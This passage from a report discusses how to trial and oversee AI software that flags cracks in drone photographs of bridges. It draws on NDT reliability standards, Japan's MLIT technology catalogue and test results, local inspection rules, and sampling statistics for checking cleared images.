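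The main score should therefore be the hit rate after review, with a limit on referrals that the team sets beforehand. With a limit of 200 images, only system A could pass. The number of defects cleared needs its own limit, because better reviewers could find more of the referred defects but will never see the cleared ones. A reviewer's request for a site visit counts as a hit only if someone makes the visit and finds the defect.

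The trial should also include photographs that are too dark or blurred to judge. The system should refer all of these. Clearing one is an error even if the surface turns out to be sound, though ordinary scoring would then count it as a success.

### Standards from aircraft and nuclear plants

The standards closest to this problem come from other kinds of inspection. The US Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), is non-binding guidance on probability of detection (POD) studies. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms* lists its contents as planning the experiment, making the specimens, collecting the data, and calculating the POD curve with its 95% confidence bounds. The handbook also covers the trade-off between detection and noise, which for crack-detection software means false calls.

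The *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), published by the nuclear industry's European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), combines practical trials with a technical justification, which is a reasoned case that the inspection will work. It also covers the qualification of personnel. Gandossi and Simola (2007) explain in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* that the outcome is generally a statement on whether there is high confidence that a particular system will find a particular range of defects in a particular component.

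In 2021, ENIQ added a recommended practice for machine learning, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning*. The qualification bodies consulted for the Finnish nuclear study thought the ENIQ framework was flexible enough to include machine learning. The technical justification is likely to be the hard part, because physics explains why a crack reflects ultrasound, but no similar argument shows that a neural network will recognise a crack at the end of a stiffener. Qualification of crack-finding software will therefore have to rely more on trials.

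Standards for software that helps people find defects also differ on whether the software may change. ASTM's guide E3327/E3327M-21 (2021) covers only systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification, which excludes those that keep learning in use. This limit is sensible for critical members, because a trial's results apply only to the version tested.

None of these documents gives a bridge owner a ready-made test for drone photographs. An owner could use the military handbook for the statistics and ENIQ's approach to argue that the trial resembles the real structure.

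### Japan's catalogue of inspection technologies

Japan has gone further than most countries in using such systems. Its Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) publishes a performance catalogue, which listed 407 technologies on 1 April 2026 (MLIT, *点検支援技術性能カタログを拡充*, 2026). Of these, 141 use images of bridges, tunnels or earthworks. The May 2026 overview lists 91 image technologies for bridges, including 24 drones and 14 analysis programs for finding cracks.

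Since the 2022 fiscal year, the rule for bridge and tunnel inspections on nationally managed roads has been to use listed technologies. MLIT makes exceptions where these technologies would not improve efficiency or maintain the quality of the work.

A listing in MLIT's performance catalogue is closer to a specification sheet than a licence. According to the catalogue's introduction, *性能カタログの活用にあたって*, the ministry sets the items, and developers supply the performance values under conditions the developers choose. Standard tests add figures that buyers can compare, but they do not guarantee performance in all conditions. The catalogue excludes "diagnosis AI", software that automates an engineer's subjective judgement of a structure's condition.

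For cracks, the main figures are the minimum crack width and the error in measuring width. According to MLIT's template for developers, *画像計測技術（橋梁）*, the minimum width shows whether a crack of that width is visible in the raw photograph, not whether the software finds it. Developers describe their AI's accuracy in a separate entry. The template gives "recall 80%" as an example and suggests explaining what counted as correct. It has no separate entry for false calls. In its sample workflow, a person deletes stains that the software has marked as cracks, but there is no step to search for cracks the software missed.

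Technologies that detect hidden delamination get a more direct test. MLIT's *標準試験方法について（橋梁）* defines both a detection rate and a false detection for them. The scoring is lenient. Any overlap with the damaged area counts as a hit, and a mark is a false detection only if it lies more than half a metre outside the area's edge, so a mark 40 cm outside would count as neither.

### Fifteen mortar panels

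The standard crack test uses 15 mortar panels on a bridge abutment and pier at the Fukushima Robot Test Field. The cracks are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 mm wide, and each width appears vertically, horizontally and diagonally. MLIT's records for December 2025 include results for a robot-mounted camera, which photographed the panels from 2.5 m, and a system using an iPhone 17 Pro, which photographed them from 1 m. The table gives their root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

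| True crack width | Error of the robot-mounted camera | Error of the phone system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mm | 0.06 mm | 0.74 mm |
| 0.1 mm | 0.04 mm | 0.76 mm |
| 0.2 mm | 0.03 mm | 0.73 mm |
| 0.3 mm | 0.09 mm | 0.50 mm |
| 1.0 mm | 0.23 mm | 0.13 mm |

Pixel size probably explains most of the difference. Based on the published camera settings, each pixel covered about 0.13 mm of mortar in the robot's images and about 0.75 mm in the phone's. Software that cannot measure less than one pixel would report every hairline crack in the phone's images as roughly 0.75 mm wide. That would make a harmless crack look serious and hide a crack's growth from 0.1 to 0.3 mm between inspections.

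The robot took 504 seconds to photograph 11.88 m², while the phone took 95. At those speeds, 1,000 m² would take about 12 hours with the robot and just over two with the phone. An owner who wants the robot's accuracy has to accept the slower speed, because a supplier who flies faster on the real bridge is no longer using the system that was tested.

Both systems also photographed eight artificial cracks set into a pier. The robot system gave a width for all eight, and the phone system recorded "none" for two. If the two records number the cracks in the same order, one of those two was the widest on the pier, which the robot measured at 0.73 mm. MLIT classed this as a check that the equipment worked, not a test of accuracy, and the record gives no detection rate. Eight cracks would be too few to establish one, since detecting all eight would show only that the rate is at least 69%, with 95%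 confidence.

The overview lists the phone system under spalling and exposed bars, although the system's name also mentions cracks. A buyer who reads only the name could easily assume it is suitable for fine cracks.

The panels are useful for comparing cameras, but each one has a crack, so they are a poor test of false calls. An older test, in 2018, was more realistic in one respect because MLIT fixed ten specimens to a real bridge pier in Shimane, some fairly clean and others with rust stains and dirt that made the cracks hard to read. Bringing back the dirty specimens and adding stained panels without cracks would make the width test more like a detection test.

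A company that inspects suspension-bridge cables tested its own system by putting black squares on a dummy cable and running six cameras past them. The cameras detected all 60 squares that were 2 mm wide, but only 24 of the 60 that were 1.5 mm wide. These figures are probably optimistic, because real paint damage has less regular edges. Still, a buyer can learn more about misses from them than from a minimum crack width.

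### When a photograph may replace a close look

Close visual inspection is still the default in Japan. Guidance revised in 2024 lets an inspector use other methods for some members if it is clear that they allow an equally reliable diagnosis, according to the Japan Bridge Engineering Center's 2025 call for bridge technologies, *「橋梁の点検支援技術」に関する公募要領*. The law leaves that judgement to a qualified person and sets no minimum detection rate for a system.

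Shizuoka City's draft manual, *画像計測技術を活用した道路橋点検マニュアル（案）* (2025), sets specific limits on this general permission. It allows image-based inspection only if the previous inspection was a close visual one without such technologies. It generally excludes steel bridges that carry more than 1,000 heavy vehicles per lane per day, and bridges with known steel cracks, serious corrosion or leaking cracks in the deck. The crew must also test the camera on site, for example by photographing a crack-width gauge fixed to the structure.

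These precautions are good but leave a gap. The manual classes cracks in steel as too difficult to detect or judge from images, yet it lets inspectors use images to grade a steel member as having "no crack". A bridge with a known crack gets a close inspection, but a new crack on another bridge could go unnoticed until that bridge's next close inspection. Alternating image-based and close inspections limits how long this can last.

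Singapore's façade rules accept drone photographs as long as a professional reviews every one. US rules are stricter for the most critical bridge steel. The National Bridge Inspection Standards normally require a hands-on inspection of nonredundant steel tension members at least every 24 months, with a qualified team leader at the bridge. Drone photographs can help the team decide where to look, but they do not replace the hands-on inspection.

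### Who answers for a missed defect

Japan's MLIT states that the inspector is responsible for interpreting and using the results, and the road authority for carrying out the inspection properly. Developers are responsible for the performance values they publish. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* likewise leaves responsibility for inspection outcomes with people, not the software.

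When software clears most of the photographs, the engineer who signs the report is vouching for surfaces that nobody has examined. The engineer can reasonably do so only with evidence that the software finds the relevant defects on that kind of structure. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren similarly writes that engineering decisions in safety-related testing at the US Air Force Research Laboratory need validation with statistical bounds on performance.

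The inspection report should state which surfaces a person examined, which ones the software cleared, and the software's version and thresholds. An engineer who lacks the trial results should be free to refuse to sign for the cleared surfaces, because a signature given without those results mainly determines who gets the blame.

### Checking cleared images

Once software is allowed to clear images, a person has to check a random sample of the cleared ones, or missed cracks will go unnoticed. However, random checks are a poor way to find a particular crack. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, a threshold of 0.2 clears 9,482 images, one of which shows a crack. A reviewer would have to check 9,008 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, which takes 58 hours at 23 seconds each, so it would make more sense to check them all.

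Random checks work better across many bridges. Suppose reviewers check 190 cleared images, or 2%, from each flight, which takes a little over an hour. If every flight has one missed crack, the chance of finding at least one after k flights is

1 − 0.98ᵏ

This reaches 95% after 149 flights and roughly 28,000 images. If the reviewers miss one crack in five, the number of flights rises to 186. As a rule of thumb, it takes 3/r clean images to show with 95% confidence that the rate of missed defects is below r.

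The check can be much more efficient if reviewers concentrate on doubtful images. In the example, the missed crack is among 1,502 images with scores between 0.05 and 0.2. If reviewers check 20% of those and 2% of the lower-scoring images, they look at 460 images per flight, which takes about three hours. They have a 95% chance of finding a missed crack within 14 flights. To estimate the total number of misses, they count each crack found in the doubtful group as five and each one found in the low-scoring group as 50.

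This shortcut works only for cracks that score just below the threshold. If the software gives a crack the same score as clean steel, the crack still has only a 2% chance of being in the sample. The random share is therefore still needed, even though reviewing it will nearly always reveal no cracks. Reviewers should also see the sampled images mixed with flagged ones, so they don't assume the sampled images are clean.

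A later close inspection is a better check, because it can reveal cracks that are hard to see in photographs. Shizuoka's alternating inspections would provide one regularly. Whenever inspectors find a crack, someone can check whether it was visible in the earlier photographs and what score the software gave it. This requires the owner to keep the original images, scores and software version.

### Missed defects and new versions

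A missed defect in a cleared image should lead to an incident report, even if the defect turns out to be harmless. The report should record why the system missed it, so the team can check other structures for defects missed for the same reason. For instance, if the system missed a crack beside a stiffener, a person should review the cleared images of similar stiffeners.

The owner also needs a rule for when to stop using the software to clear images. Suppose the checks would find an average of two missed cracks a year if the software performed as well as it did in the trial. The probability of finding six or more in a year would then be only about 1.7%. It would be reasonable at that point to return to full human review until someone explains the increase. For a critical member, a single confirmed miss is enough reason to stop.

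A changed system needs a new test because it may have the same overall hit rate but miss different cracks. Suppose the old version missed five of 299 cracks and the new one misses five different ones. An owner who had learned to check the old weak spots would now be checking the wrong places. Running both versions on the same images shows which cracks each one misses. But the team can't keep choosing versions by their results on one test set, so it should hold back some defects for a final trial.

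A useful rule in Japan's 2025 call allows developers to correct an address or other minor details without a test, but requires them to retest if they change a component that the performance values depend on. For an inspection system, those components should include the camera, lens, flight distance, model, thresholds and the instructions given to a vision-language model. If a supplier updates an online model without notice, the owner cannot know whether the trial still applies, so the contract should fix the version or require notice of every change.

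### Starting now or waiting

There is a good case for using these systems now, alongside ordinary inspection, because human inspectors miss many cracks and can't easily see some places. 餘久保 and 白戸 (2020) note in *道路構造物の点検・監視の高度化と省力化に向けた取組み* that some parts of a bridge are hidden from outside, and that a uniform requirement to get close to every part can be excessive for some parts. If a drone photographs a surface that nobody would otherwise have examined, even software that misses many defects can find something useful.

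The case for waiting is that a tool added to human inspection can gradually replace it. Inspectors may search less carefully once they know that software will check the images, and an owner who has paid for drones will be under pressure to save money on access vehicles. False calls also take time away from other work. The Japanese catalogue shows that use can become routine before buyers have comparable figures for misses and false calls.

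But an owner who waits for the missing evidence could wait decades. If its inspectors find five new fatigue cracks in critical members each year, collecting 29 takes about six years and collecting 299 takes about 60. Twelve such owners could collect 299 in five years if they photographed their cracks before marking them and shared the images. Those images would still leave out cracks that inspectors missed, so the owners should also test some of the members with ultrasound.

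The better course is to start using the software now without letting it clear any images. Inspectors and software search separately, and the owner follows up every finding. Owners should budget for this, as it costs more than an ordinary inspection. Permission to clear images can then be granted separately for each type of surface and defect, after a blind trial. That permission is likely to be many years away for fatigue cracks in critical steel members, and hands-on inspection should continue in the meantime.
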